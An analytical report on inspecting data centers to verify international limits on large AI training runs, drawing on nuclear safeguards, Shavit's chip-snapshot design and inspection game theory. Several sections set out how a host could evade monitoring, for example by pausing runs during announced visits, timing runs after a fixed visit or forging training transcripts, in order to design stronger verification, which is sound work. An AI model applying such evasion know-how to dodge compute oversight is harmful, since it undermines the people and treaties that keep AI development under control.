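A finished model can be put to use sooner than the finished metal parts for a nuclear bomb. A state with those parts still has to assemble and deliver the bomb, and it needs the same amount of material again for a second one. A model with one trillion parameters takes less than half an hour to send over an ordinary 10-gigabit connection. A single Rubin rack has 20.7 terabytes of fast memory, enough to hold the model several times over. If each copy needs eight chips, the 100,000 chips that trained the model could immediately run 12,500 copies of it.

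There are two reasons to think the host would need somewhat longer than the run itself. A model straight from pretraining is good at continuing text but usually needs further training before it follows instructions reliably. Some kinds of harm may also require using the model on a large scale, which takes many chips. But the host could do the further training at another site, and a small number of chips might be enough for a cyberattack. Unlike a half-finished bomb component, a partly trained model can also be used, and one that has completed 80% of its training may be nearly as capable as the final version. The inspectorate should therefore not count on extra time after the run, and in some cases it may have less time than the full run takes.

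### Would late detection be good enough?

The IAEA defends its one-month goal by arguing that the risk of exposure deters states even when detection comes late. The same argument could apply to AI. A government caught after a prohibited run would permanently damage its credibility and could lose access to chips, and its rivals could resume their own training. If algorithms continue to improve threefold each year, those rivals could match the illicit model a year later with a third of the computing, so the violator's lead would be temporary.

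Other governments could also respond to a late detection, even without finding every copy of the model. Large-scale use requires data centers, and these governments would know where the declared ones are. They could demand that the host shut some of them down or admit inspectors to monitor what the chips are running. They could also strengthen their own computer security before the host made full use of the model.

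However, they could never confirm that the host had deleted the model, because it could have kept another copy. Diverted plutonium, by contrast, can be weighed when a state surrenders it, subject to measurement errors. Thieves might also have taken a copy of the model, and punishing the host would not bring it back. Deterrence is weakest against a government that expects to gain a decisive advantage before anyone can respond. It might use the new model for research into a still more capable one. Anthropic's promise to wait 14 days before doing this implies that a developer could otherwise begin almost immediately.

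Late detection is therefore worth having if the purpose of the agreement is to slow a race, since each violation then gives a limited advantage that the other side can answer. It isn't adequate if the parties fear that a single model could do irreversible damage. In that case, inspectors have to discover the run while the host can still be made to stop, and Cochran's condition for nuclear inspections applies:

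time between checks + time to confirm + time to respond < duration of the run

Suppose inspectors need five days to confirm a suspicion and governments need ten more to stop the run. To stop a 29-day run in time, inspectors have to check at least every two weeks. A 3.8-day run at Abilene would finish before inspectors could confirm a suspicion, however often they checked.

Faster decisions would help, but at the largest sites the parties may also have to slow the run itself. Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting how much data can flow in and out of small groups of chips, for instance groups of 128. Each group could still process customers' queries but could not efficiently exchange the much larger volumes of data that a big training run requires. On its own, a group of 128 H100-class chips would need about six years to perform 10²⁵ FLOP. Inspectors would have to check that nobody had removed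 the restriction, and the host would need time to rewire the site before a large run could begin.

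## Announced visits at fixed intervals

Announced visits at regular intervals can't catch a careful host if a run leaves no evidence. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes less than four days at a site the size of Abilene, so it fits between two weekly visits. The host can pause a longer run during each visit with little delay. If a run needs 29 days of computing and inspectors spend one day a week at the site, the host can switch the chips to customer work on those days and still finish the run in 33 days.

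More frequent visits slow the run down but make it no easier to find. If inspectors came twice as often, the same run would take about 40 days, and on every visit they would still see chips answering customers' questions. The delay becomes prohibitive only when visits are so frequent that the inspectors are effectively resident. Until then, the host's main risk is a mistake, such as a job that fails to stop before inspectors arrive or an employee who reveals the run.

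### When evidence survives until the next visit

Announced visits can still work when the evidence lasts. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) distinguishes checks that catch a prohibited job while it is running from audits that expose false declarations afterwards. An audit can take place on an announced date because inspectors are examining records of the weeks since their last visit. Advance notice doesn't help the host hide what happened in those weeks, as long as the host can't change the records.

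When inspectors can rely on records of past runs, the interval between visits affects only how late they discover a run. If the host starts a four-day run just after a visit, quarterly inspectors find it about 86 days after it ends, and monthly inspectors about 26 days after. The records have to survive for at least one full interval, so a longer interval requires the host to store more data.

### Shavit's design: random snapshots and scheduled visits

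Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, worked out the first full design for announced inspections at fixed intervals. In his design, the chips record their work at random moments, so the visits don't have to be random.

During training, each chip holds part of the model's parameters. At random moments, the chip's firmware (its built-in control software) briefly freezes the chip and copies these parameters to the host's own storage. The firmware also computes a hash of the copy, a short code that practically no other data would produce, and saves it on the chip in memory that only the firmware can write to. Inspectors can later demand the copy from the host and check it against the hash. If the copies were made at fixed times, the host could swap in harmless parameters just beforehand, and announced visits have the same weakness.

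Inspectors can learn little from a fragment of a model alone, so the operator must also keep a transcript of every training run, containing the settings, the training data in order and a series of checkpoints. For each hash on an inspected chip, the host provides the matching transcript, hashed to protect trade secrets. The two sides then repeat parts of the training on a cluster they both trust, to check whether the transcript leads to the snapshot. A genuine transcript shows how large the run was. The host needs transcripts for small runs too, because a fragment from a small run looks like one from a large run.

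The inspectors examine only a random sample of the chips. They check each sampled chip's serial number against a registry, read its hashes and look for signs of tampering. A state with unlimited access to its own chips could defeat the firmware, but Shavit expects most such attacks to leave physical damage. If the host doesn't want foreigners in the building, it can remove the storage drives and send the servers to a neutral site.

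The hashes stay on the chips after a run, so inspectors discover it within about one interval of its end. Announcing the date does little harm, because the host can't erase the hashes. The host could still claim that it threw away the incriminating chips because they had failed. Shavit proposes investigating if many chips disappear. An inspectorate could also require the host to keep broken chips until the next visit.

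### How many chips to check

If a share f of the host's chips took part in a run and inspectors check s chips at random, the probability that they pick at least one of those involved is

P = 1 − (1 − f)^s.

Each sampled chip has a probability of 1 − f of being uninvolved in the run, and the inspectors miss the run only if all s sampled chips are uninvolved. This is the same calculation as for the plutonium cans, simplified because the stock is so large that removing a few chips barely changes the odds.

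| Share of chips in the run | Chips to check for a 90% chance | Chips to check for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 | 29 |
| 1% | 230 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 2,995 |

The required sample size depends on the share of chips that took part and hardly at all on the total. If at least 1% took part, 299 chips are enough whether the host has 100,000 or a million. Shavit thinks one inspector could check at least 1,000 chips a year, so four visits a year with 299 chips each would need little more than one inspector. The inspectors have to draw each chip separately, because the 72 chips in a rack probably worked on the same job and checking all of them reveals little more than checking one.

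A chip that took part in the run may not have recorded a snapshot of it. If the firmware takes r snapshots a day on average and the chip is used in the run for T days, the probability that it holds at least one is 1 − e^(−rT), and f must be multiplied by this probability. Shavit's example uses one snapshot every ten days. At that rate, 95% of the chips involved in a 30-day run would hold a snapshot, and the sample needed for f = 1% would grow from 299 to 314.

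Despite this gap, inspectors would probably detect even a very short run. In a 3.8-day run at Abilene, only 32% of the chips would record a snapshot, but the run would occupy every chip at the site, so checking eight of them would give a 95% chance of finding one. Shavit proves that spreading a run over more chips for less time never makes it harder to detect, because the total number of snapshots stays the same. Using fewer chips for longer helps the host only slightly, because inspectors return several times during the run. In Shavit's calculations, it lowers the chance of detection by less than 5%.

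Inspectors have to check more chips when the run is smaller or the host has more chips. To detect a run of 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP spread over a year with 90% probability, Shavit calculates that they would have to check 60 chips a year if the host has 100,000 H100s, and about 6,000 if it has ten million. For a run of 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, they would have to check about 3,000 a year if the host has 100,000. He also estimates that finding any run of 10²⁵ FLOP in the world would take 232 inspectors checking 232,000 chips a year, assuming a world stock of ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. By comparison, the IAEA had 280 inspectors in 2021. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a world stock of 20.2 million AI chips, which would roughly double the work if those chips were as fast as Shavit assumed.

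These figures apply to runs of at least twice the limit. Shavit counts only snapshots taken after a run passes the limit, because an earlier snapshot doesn't show that the host went on to exceed it. An inspectorate that wants to catch runs at the limit has to set its threshold at half the limit. To catch them before they finish, it has to set the threshold even lower and check chips continually.

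### What the design assumes

Sampling chips is easier than meeting the conditions it depends on. Every chip needs hardware that runs only firmware signed by the manufacturer, and manufacturers must sign only firmware that takes snapshots. A rival state would also want proof that the manufacturer hadn't built in a way to switch the logging off. Hundreds of thousands of AI chips were already in use in 2023, many without the necessary hardware. The registry must also be complete, because inspectors can sample only the chips listed in it.

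Shavit also concedes that some chips would have to be exempt. AI chips can run climate models and other scientific software, and he knew of no simple way for the firmware to tell these jobs from training. The inspectors' conclusions would apply only to the chips the host let them monitor. This gap is serious at today's scale, because if a host with a million H100-class chips exempted 5% of them, those 50,000 chips could complete 10²⁶ FLOP in 58 days.

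The hardest problem is proving that a transcript is genuine. A cheating host knows what it really trained and may be willing to use more computing power on a forgery than on the run itself. It might present one long run as several short ones. Shavit suggests making the host commit to its settings and data before training starts, when it can't yet know what the snapshots will contain. That doesn't work well for reinforcement learning, because the model generates much of the data during training. Shavit left finding a secure and efficient method as an open problem.

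### How far such logging had come by 2026

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes how an inspector can test whether particular data went into a training run. The method works because a model temporarily fits the data it has just seen unusually well. The paper's checks caught every attack known from earlier research on proofs of training. Later researchers object that methods like this can miss a small amount of undeclared data. That matters for someone looking for a hidden flaw in a model, but much less for enforcing a FLOP limit, since a few extra documents add almost nothing to the total computation.

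If repeating the training gives a different result, that doesn't prove fraud, because the same computation can give slightly different numbers on different hardware (*Hawkeye*, 2026). In *OPEN-1B* (2026), Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues removed these differences by fixing the order of every operation. They trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters on 48 H100s for about 28 days and published a hash for each step. Anyone can repeat a step on an ordinary computer and should get exactly the same result. The method used about five times as much computing as normal training, and the run used roughly 4 × 10²¹ FLOP, some 26,000 times less than 10²⁶.

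Liu and Sharma's *Training Witnesses* (2026) describes a method with much lower overhead. The software adds a signed entry to a record at every training step and repeats only a few randomly chosen steps. It slowed the training of a two-billion-parameter model by at most 19%. In the practical version, however, an obfuscated program on the trainer's own machine produces the signatures, and the method relies on the trainer being unable to reverse-engineer it. That assumption may be reasonable if the trainer is a university laboratory, but probably not if it is a government with its own intelligence service.

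Both methods let a willing developer prove how it produced a model, but they would not reveal a second run that the developer never mentioned, which is the kind inspectors most need to find. Finding such a run requires records that the host cannot avoid making, either in the chips or in instruments such as the network taps that *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes.

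Logging inside the chips has advanced less. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) reports that activity counters already present in NVIDIA's chips can distinguish training from other work with 98.2% accuracy, which might reduce the need for exempt chips. The result holds only if the host can't falsify the readings, and protections against that have yet to be added. Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes Shavit's kind of proof as plausible but lacking a working prototype. It cites an estimate that a related device, a tamper-resistant counter of each chip's operations, would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy widely. Scher and Thiergart were more hopeful about attaching a secure processor to existing chips. They thought engineers could design and test one in less than two years.

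An agreement that took effect in 2027 would therefore start without records that a rival state could trust. Inspectors could still compare the operator's job logs with electricity meter readings on announced dates. This might catch a careless host, but it isn't a reliable way to catch one that hides violations well.

### What announced visits are good for

Some inspection work doesn't depend on surprise, and much of it goes better when the host has notice. A full count of the chips is the clearest example. A site with 100,000 chips in racks of 72 has about 1,400 racks, and the host's staff have to open them and escort the inspectors. The IAEA's yearly check of nuclear material requires similar preparation. A host that had moved chips elsewhere could bring them back for the count, so inspectors also need seals or cameras that show whether equipment has left the building between visits. Ansari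 rates physical inspection as ready for use now, so this part of an agreement doesn't have to wait for new chips.

The instruments need regular visits. Inspectors have to replace full storage drives, test sensors and examine seals, and they need to bring the right parts and specialists. If the interval between visits is longer than an instrument's storage lasts, the record has a gap, and the host may be able to work out when the gap occurs.

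Examining a chip for tampering usually means taking it out of service. In a large training job, thousands of chips must synchronize at every step, so removing one unexpectedly can hold up the entire job. Operators already stop equipment for maintenance, and visits scheduled for those days cause little extra disruption. Advance notice also gives the host time to cover or remove equipment that the agreement doesn't entitle inspectors to see, which avoids disputes when they arrive.

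Fixed dates also prevent the host from choosing a flattering moment. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) warns that an AI company free to pick its own review dates might invite reviewers only when its compliance looks good. It adds that regular reviews can still be too infrequent for the pace of AI development. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) calls for independent evaluators to work inside AI companies. It accepts periodic reviews as a temporary measure where continuous assessment isn't yet feasible, but not as an equivalent.

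A published timetable makes obstruction easy to recognise. If inspectors are due on 1 March and the host turns them away, the other parties know the same day, and the host can't claim that it had no time to prepare.

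## Random visits and the probability of catching a run

A visit on a secret date can catch a run that leaves no records, because the host doesn't know when to switch the chips to other work. The simplest way for the inspectorate to choose such dates is to draw a random number every morning and send a team with a probability of 12/365, which averages 12 visits a year. Earlier visits don't affect the draw, so a site inspected yesterday is as likely to be inspected today as one last inspected three months ago.

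On any given day, the probability that nobody comes is 1 − 12/365. The probability that nobody comes on any of 30 days is this number multiplied by itself 30 times, or about 37%. If the inspectorate made its draws every hour or every minute instead, at the same average rate, the result would approach e^(−λD), where λ is the average number of visits per day, D is the length of the run in days and e is about 2.718. The probability of at least one visit during the run is therefore

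P = 1 − e^(−λD).

| Average visits per year | 3-day run | 30-day run | 90-day run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3% | 28% | 63% |
| 12 | 9% | 63% | 95% |
| 28 | 21% | 90% | 99.9% |
| 52 | 35% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 280 | 90% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Twelve random visits a year have a 63% chance of catching a 30-day run but only a 9% chance of catching a 3-day run. For a 90% chance, the expected number of visits during the run (λD) has to be about 2.3. That would take 28 visits a year for the 30-day run, about 220 for the 3.8-day run at Abilene, and 280 for the 3-day run. Since 280 visits a year is more than five a week, the site might as well have resident inspectors at that point.

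### What the formula leaves out

Inspectors may be in the building during a run and not recognise it. If each visit has a probability p of recognising the run, only that share of visits counts, and the formula becomes

P = 1 − e^(−pλD).

With p = 0.5, the inspectorate needs twice as many visits for the same result. The value of p depends on what inspectors may examine and how much notice they give, since a host with enough warning can pause the run before the inspectors arrive.

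The formula also assumes that each visit is an independent chance to recognise the run. That may be too optimistic, because a disguise that fools one team will probably fool the next. Suppose the host's disguise has a 50% chance of working, and works either on every visit or on none. The detection probability then never exceeds 50%, so more visits can't make up for poor access.

If inspectors have to stop a run, not just discover it, they must visit early enough to do so. In the earlier example of a 29-day run that takes 15 days to confirm and stop, they must visit in the first 14 days. Twelve visits a year give a 37% chance of this, and a 90% chance requires 60 visits a year. Evidence that outlasts a run extends the period in which a visit can detect it. If the traces of a 3-day run survive for another 30 days, 12 visits a year have a 66% chance of finding them, up from 9%.

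Dividing the run into short stretches with pauses between them doesn't help the host, because the total number of days at risk stays the same. The host can reduce the time at risk by using more chips, and ten times as many chips cut it to a tenth. In Shavit's design for logging inside the chips, however, a shorter run on more chips is no harder to detect.

### Why one random visit a month is weaker

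An inspectorate might prefer to make exactly one visit in each calendar month, on a random date. This is easier to staff, and no gap between visits can exceed two months. With daily draws, about one gap in 20 would be longer than 90 days.

Against a host that couldn't see the inspectors, the monthly rule would work better than daily draws. It would catch a 30-day run starting on an arbitrary date 83% of the time, compared with 63% for daily draws. But a host knows when inspectors have been in its building, and once they have made the month's visit, they can't return until the next month. In a 30-day month, there is a 90% chance that at least three days remain after the visit, enough for a 3-day run with no risk of inspection.

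For a longer run, the host can wait for a month in which the visit falls within the first three days, which happens about once in ten months. If it starts a 30-day run right after that visit, the run ends no later than the third day of the following month, so the host has at least a 90% chance of finishing before the next visit. Under daily draws, its chance would be 37% whenever it started. An inspectorate that wants the regularity of monthly visits could add a few visits by daily draw, so that the host still risks another visit after the monthly one.

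### Dresher's inspection game

Game theorists have studied this problem since the early 1960s using mathematical models called inspection games. In these games, an inspector with limited resources tries to catch or deter someone who has a reason to break the rules and plans around the inspections. In *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, written at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, Dresher (1962) considered an inspector who is allowed to examine only a fixed number of items or events, such as weapons from an assembly line or earth tremors that might be secret nuclear tests.

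In a version for visits, the inspectorate has m visits to use over n months. The host can count the visits and may violate the agreement once, in a month of its choice. Each month, the two sides decide at the same time whether to visit and whether to violate. The inspectorate scores +1 if it visits in the month of the violation, −1 if the violation succeeds and 0 if the host complies throughout. The host's score is the negative of the inspectorate's.

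Dresher solved the game backwards. If no visits are left, the host violates safely and the inspectorate scores −1. If there are as many visits as months, the host complies and the score is 0. Every other case reduces to a choice in the current month followed by a shorter game whose value is already known. For two months and one visit, the inspectorate's scores are:

| First month | Host complies | Host violates |
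|---|---|---|
| Inspectors visit | −1 | +1 |
| Inspectors stay away | 0 | −1 |

The −1 at the top left is the payoff when the inspectorate wastes its visit in the first month, which leaves the host free to break the rules in the second. The 0 below it is the payoff when the inspectorate still has its visit for the second month, so the host complies in both months.

Suppose the inspectorate visits in the first month with probability x. If the host complies in that month, the average score is −x. If it violates, the average score is x − (1 − x), or 2x − 1. The inspectorate does best when these two scores are equal, so −x = 2x − 1 and x = 1/3. The value of the game is then −1/3. By the same reasoning, the host violates in the first month with probability 1/3.

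These results feed into the three-month game. With one visit for three months, the inspectorate should use it in the first month with probability 1/4, and the value is −1/2. In general, the value is

v(n, m) = −C(n − 1, m) / [C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, m)],

where C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m months out of n. For six visits in 12 months, it is −462/2,510, or about −0.18. The inspectorate should visit in the first month with a probability of 41%, less than the 50% that an even spread would suggest. It holds visits back because the host is free once they run out.

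von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, extended the model to a host that may violate several times, with a different reward each time. The inspectorate's best plan turns out to depend only on the months and visits that remain, provided the penalty for each violation is proportional to its reward. This is useful at a data center because inspectors who were absent last month may have no idea whether a run took place. In this model, they don't need to know in order to plan the next visit.

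### Does it pay the host to wait for the last visit?

In *Inspection Games over Time*, a monograph prepared for a German programme that supports IAEA safeguards, Avenhaus and Krieger (2020) find that waiting for the last visit and then violating is not an optimal strategy for the host in any of the games they analyse. If the host always waited, the inspectorate could save its last visit for the final period, and the host would gain nothing by waiting. They therefore call faulty an argument they have heard from practitioners, that the host can simply use this strategy if the number of visits is fixed.

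Their objection holds for an inspectorate that can hold visits back in this way, but not for one that makes a single visit, equally likely to fall on any day of the month. A host that waits for that visit before starting a run will sometimes have too little of the month left, but it will never be caught. Von Stengel's solution for a single visit corrects for this by making the visit more likely in the last period. If the penalty equals the reward, the visit is twice as likely to fall in the last period as in any other.

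Avenhaus and Krieger also test whether it helps to fix only the average number of visits, so that the host never knows whether another is coming. In their example, the host does equally well either way. But they assume the host must violate once before the period ends. The difference matters for a host that is free to comply, because it can use the visit count to decide whether cheating is safe. In their analysis of Dresher's game with general payoffs, no inspection plan with a fixed number of visits fully deters a host that can see how many visits are left.

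### Announcing the odds

In 1966 Michael Maschler changed two things in Dresher's game. He assumed that a violation is bad for the inspectorate even if inspectors catch it, because the agreement has failed to prevent it. He also let the inspectorate announce its inspection probabilities in advance and commit to them, using something like a roulette wheel that the host can check. The dates remain secret until the wheel picks them.

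In the two-month example, suppose the inspectorate loses 1 from a successful violation and 0.5 from one it catches. Without an announcement, its expected loss is 2/3. If it announces and commits to a probability of 1/3, or slightly more, of visiting in the first month, the host has no reason to violate in that month. One time in three, the visit takes place in the first month and the host violates in the second, so the expected loss falls to 1/3. Von Stengel shows that in longer games, too, the host complies as long as any visits remain.

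The announcement works because it removes the inspectorate's temptation to skip visits when it expects the host to comply. A host that foresees skipped visits has a reason to violate. Real inspectorates face a similar temptation when years of clean findings make visits look like a waste of money, but under a treaty that fixes the probability of a visit, the visits continue.

Even with an announcement, the host violates as soon as the visits run out. Von Stengel suggests a treaty could instead set an overall frequency of inspections and use a public randomising device. A daily draw at a published rate does this, so the visits never run out.

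### When delay is what counts

In Dresher's game, a visit that misses the violation is worthless. Avenhaus and Krieger call this the critical-time approach and trace it to the IAEA's conversion times. At a data center, the critical time is the length of the run plus the time the evidence survives afterward. Avenhaus and Krieger contrast this approach with "playing for time", which fits a data center with reliable records. In that approach, inspectors always discover the violation eventually, and the host wants to delay the discovery as long as possible.

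*Playing for time* (Avenhaus and Canty, 2005) analyses a game of this type in which both sides can adjust their plans as they go. The simplest case has one interim visit during the year and a thorough check at the end. A host that can see the inspectors can sensibly start a run either on 1 January or just after the interim visit. If the visit is in the middle of the year, either choice gives the host about 183 days before discovery. Moving the visit earlier shortens the delay for the first option and lengthens it for the second by the same amount. Choosing the date at random therefore doesn't shorten the average delay. Avenhaus and Krieger find, to their surprise, that fixed dates are optimal in this class of games.

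The answer changes if the host can't tell when the interim check happens, for instance because inspectors read an instrument remotely. Diamond's 1982 model, which the monograph also covers, applies to this case. The inspectorate picks a random number u, uniformly between 0 and 1, and checks after a fraction 1 − e^(−u) of the year. The check always falls in the first 63% of the year, because the final check will soon reveal any violation that starts later. This limits the host's expected delay to 1/e of the year, or 134 days. Picking a date uniformly from the whole year would do no better than a fixed date, since a host that started on 1 January would still have 183 days on average. *Imperfect inspection games over time* extends the model to checks that can miss a violation or raise a false alarm.

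Random visits are most valuable where evidence disappears quickly. If the records last and the host can see inspectors arrive, scheduled visits keep the delay in detecting a run just as short and are easier to organise.

### How likely detection has to be

An inspectorate that wants to prevent runs doesn't need to catch every one. *Timely inspection and deterrence* (2001) defines deterrence by comparing expected gains: inspections deter a violation if the host expects to gain less from it than from complying. Suppose a run that escapes detection is worth a certain gain to the host, one that inspectors catch costs it a penalty, and compliance is worth zero. The host complies if

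P × penalty > (1 − P) × gain, or P > gain / (gain + penalty).

Suppose the gain is 100 and the penalty 300, in any unit. To deter a run, detection then has to be more than 25% likely. If inspectors always recognise a run when they visit, this takes four random visits a year for a 30-day run and 35 for a 3-day run. A 90% chance of detection would take 28 and 280 visits, so an inspectorate with a small staff could still be effective by aiming for the lower threshold.

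The number of visits needed depends heavily on the gain. If the host expects the new model to give it a decisive advantage worth 900, and the penalty stays at 300, P has to exceed 75%. That takes 17 visits a year for a 30-day run and 169 for a 3-day run.

The penalty must also be calculated net of anything the host keeps. If inspectors discover the run too late and the host keeps a model worth 100, a penalty of 300 is effectively only 200, and the required probability of detection rises from 25% to 33%. If the model is worth 900, the host still gains 600 after being caught, so no number of visits can deter it. The only remedies are to raise the penalty or to stop the run before the host has a useful model.

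False alarms also weaken deterrence, because an honest host that repeatedly has to answer false accusations gains less from complying. In one of Avenhaus and Krieger's models, the more false alarms harm the host, the larger the share of periods in which inspectors must visit.

Inspectors can estimate p and count their visits, but nobody can measure how much a government values a better model. Avenhaus and Krieger call such values political parameters, to distinguish them from technical ones such as detection probabilities. A cautious inspectorate would assume a large gain and a modest penalty, then calculate how many visits those assumptions require.

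Each additional visit to a site raises P by less than the one before, which also affects how to divide visits between hosts. *Efficient distributions of arms-control inspection effort* models two inspected parties and finds that, with diminishing returns like these, the inspectorate should spread its effort over both. Concentrating on one, chosen at random, is better only when each extra unit of effort raises the probability of detection by more than the last.

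### Could the host predict the date?

All these figures assume that the host can't foresee a visit. The most obvious problem is that visits may be limited to the working week. Avenhaus and Krieger point out that inspectors might not get access at, say, 2:17 on a Sunday morning. If visits take place only on weekdays, a host can start a 3-day run on Friday evening and inspectors could visit on only one working day of the run. At 12 visits a year, the chance of a visit during the run falls from 9% to less than 5%. An agreement that relies on random visits to large sites needs to give inspectors the right to enter at weekends and on public holidays.

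People who choose dates by hand also tend to avoid visiting the same place twice in quick succession, which would give the host a week without inspectors after every visit. This pattern would show up in the record of past visits. If dates are drawn at random, at 12 visits a year, the next visit comes within seven days about one time in five, or roughly seven times in three years. The chance of no such visits in three years is about one in 4,000, so if there were none, somebody was probably not following the draw.

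A stolen schedule would do more damage. If the inspectorate drew all 12 dates in January and the host obtained the list, the longest gap between visits would be about 89 days on average. Regular monthly visits leave gaps of only 30 days, so a leaked random schedule is worse than a published regular one. Drawing lots each morning avoids this because there is no list to steal. If the host learns of only half the visits in time to pause its run, the chance of catching a 30-day run still falls from 63% to 39%.

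Travel can reveal a visit in advance even when the random draw is secure. Foreign inspectors need visas, flights and hotel rooms, and the host state's border police may know of their arrival before the data center does. Inspectors who live in the country and cover several sites from one office would reveal less, since leaving the office wouldn't show which site they were going to.

The host may suspect that the inspectorate isn't choosing visit days at random and instead sends teams whenever it hopes to learn a commercial secret. To address this, the inspectorate could choose a secret number at the start of the year and publish its hash. Each morning it would combine the number with the result of a public lottery to decide whether to visit. In December it would disclose the number so the host could recompute every draw. A spy who stole the number earlier would still need each day's lottery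 result, so they would learn of a visit hours ahead instead of months.

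## How much notice the host gets

A random date surprises the host only until the inspectorate gives notice. After that, the host can change anything it has time to change before the inspectors arrive. The IAEA defines random and short-notice inspections separately in its 2022 glossary, and a visit can be one without the other. If the inspectorate picks a date at random but announces it a week ahead, the host has a week to stop a prohibited run.

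The glossary also has a term for what the host can destroy in that time. The persistence time of an event is the period during which inspectors could still detect evidence of it. The IAEA combines persistence times with the frequency of inspections to calculate how likely inspectors are to arrive while there is something to find. If the host stops the activity as soon as it receives notice, a visit can reveal it only if

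time the evidence survives after the activity stops > time from notice to access.

Even with short notice, the host can change the traffic between chips before inspectors arrive. The gap left by a missing rack will usually still be there, as will a record that the host can't alter.

### From the first notice to the door

Inspectors from abroad have to announce their visit, enter the country, name the site, travel there and get through the gate. In the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km, and each could inspect the other's declared sites at short notice. The treaty's inspection protocol set a time limit for each step (U.S. Department of State, *INF Treaty*, 1987).

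| Step | Time limit for short-notice inspections |
|---|---|
| Notice that a team is coming | At least 16 hours before it lands |
| Naming of the site | 4 to 24 hours after the expected landing |
| Ban on removing missiles and related equipment from the site | Within 1 hour of the time set for naming it |
| Team's arrival at the site | Within 9 hours of the time set for naming it |
| Briefing and safety procedures | At most 1 hour |
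| Inspection | At most 24 hours, or 32 if the escorts agree |

The host state therefore had at least 20 hours' warning that inspectors were coming, but learned which site they had chosen at most about ten hours before the inspection began. For inspections of missiles being destroyed, where surprise served no purpose, the inspecting side gave at least 72 hours' notice and named the site at the outset.

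The two governments exchanged lists of up to 200 inspectors in advance, issued visas valid for at least two years and gave each other's aircraft a standing clearance number. Visa applications therefore couldn't reveal an upcoming visit. If a delay kept inspectors from reaching the site on time, they could cancel without using up one of their allotted inspections.

According to Harahan's *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*, the official history of the agency that ran the inspections, American teams usually met in Washington, then collected their equipment and final instructions in Frankfurt and flew on to Moscow. Teams bound for the eastern Soviet Union instead went through Yokota, near Tokyo, to Ulan-Ude. Inspectors had to enter at the airport nearest the site, so the hosts could narrow down the destination from where the team landed. But 130 sites in the Soviet Union and its allies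 were open to inspection when the treaty took effect, so many candidates remained. A country with only five large data centers could prepare all of them as soon as it heard that a team was coming, so withholding the site's name would achieve little.

New START, the 2010 treaty on American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, gave hosts more warning by requiring inspectors to announce themselves at least 32 hours before landing. The treaty took effect in February 2011, and the parties extended it in 2021 to February 2026, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New START Fact Sheet* (2024). Its negotiators could accept the longer notice partly because a host can't get rid of a missile silo or a bomber base in a day and a half, though it can get rid of a computing job in that time.

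### Notice at nuclear plants

For routine inspections, the IAEA gives at least 24 hours' notice at facilities with plutonium or with uranium enriched above 5%, and a week's notice everywhere else. It may also carry out some of these inspections without notice.

The Additional Protocol, which opens more locations to inspectors, normally requires at least 24 hours' notice. But inspectors who are already at a nuclear site for another inspection can ask to see any other building there at two hours' notice, or less in exceptional circumstances. This rule would suit a data center campus with several halls. Inspectors counting the chips in one hall could ask to enter another, and the host could not use the inspectors' travel time to prepare it.

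Inspectors may have to wait to enter even when an inspection is "unannounced". In droit-bilingue.ch's *Safeguards Ordinance of 4 June 2021* (2021), a copy of Switzerland's rules for nuclear operators, the plant has two hours to let inspectors in at an unannounced inspection. The English version counts from their arrival and the German version from the announcement. If inspectors telephone from an airport three hours away, the plant has to let them in within two hours of the call under the German version, but within five under the English. A data center agreement therefore needs to specify exactly when the time limit starts.

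### Declaring first: random visits to fuel plants

Fuel fabrication plants turn enriched uranium into reactor fuel. Material arrives and leaves all year, so inspectors who visit only occasionally miss most of it. A host could also lend material to a second plant so that inspectors count it at both. The IAEA can prevent this by inspecting both plants at the same time, but that takes two teams.

Short-notice random inspections are a cheaper solution. *Field test of short-notice random inspections for inventory-change verification* describes an IAEA trial at a plant handling low-enriched uranium. The operator regularly submits declarations to a "mailbox" for the inspectors, stating what each item contains before knowing whether they will come to check it. The item then has to stay at the plant for an agreed time. Inspectors arrive on a random date, measure items that are still there and compare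 the results with the declarations. Because the operator can't tell which items they will measure, a match also supports its declarations for items that have already left.

Suppose an operator makes false declarations about ten items over a year, several weeks apart, and each item has to stay available for six days. If inspectors visit on random days, 12 times a year on average, they have an 18% chance of arriving while a particular false item is still there. Their chance of arriving in time for at least one of the ten is 86%, by the same formula that gives the odds of catching a training run. These are also the chances of detection if inspectors measure every available item and recognise a false one.

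Advance notice weakens an inspection much less under this arrangement because, when the operator learns of the visit, it can't withdraw a false declaration and has only a few hours to make the material match it.

A data center operator could make similar commitments. Each morning, before the inspectorate drew lots, it would submit a plan of the jobs it intended to run and a hash of the previous day's job log. If inspectors came, the operator would have to produce a log that matched the hash, so it couldn't rewrite the log after receiving notice. It would also keep checkpoints and training data for an agreed period, just as uranium is kept at the plant.

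A hash proves only that nobody has changed the log since the operator submitted it. To detect a log that was false from the start, inspectors need something independent to compare it with, such as the electricity supplier's readings or records made inside the chips. At a fuel plant, by contrast, they can measure the uranium itself.

### Unannounced access to centrifuge halls

Inspections of uranium enrichment plants have to surprise the operator without exposing its industrial secrets. Gas centrifuges enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas, and operators link many of them into groups called cascades. A plant declared to produce uranium enriched to 5% or less could produce more highly enriched material for weapons if the operator changed how the plant runs or its piping. Inspectors therefore want to see the cascade halls, which contain the operator's most valuable technology.

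The IAEA uses limited-frequency unannounced access, which lets inspectors enter a plant's halls at short notice a limited number of times. Inspectors carry out activities agreed in advance. They look at the equipment, measure radiation, check seals and take samples. How often they enter and what they do depend on the plant's design and operation.

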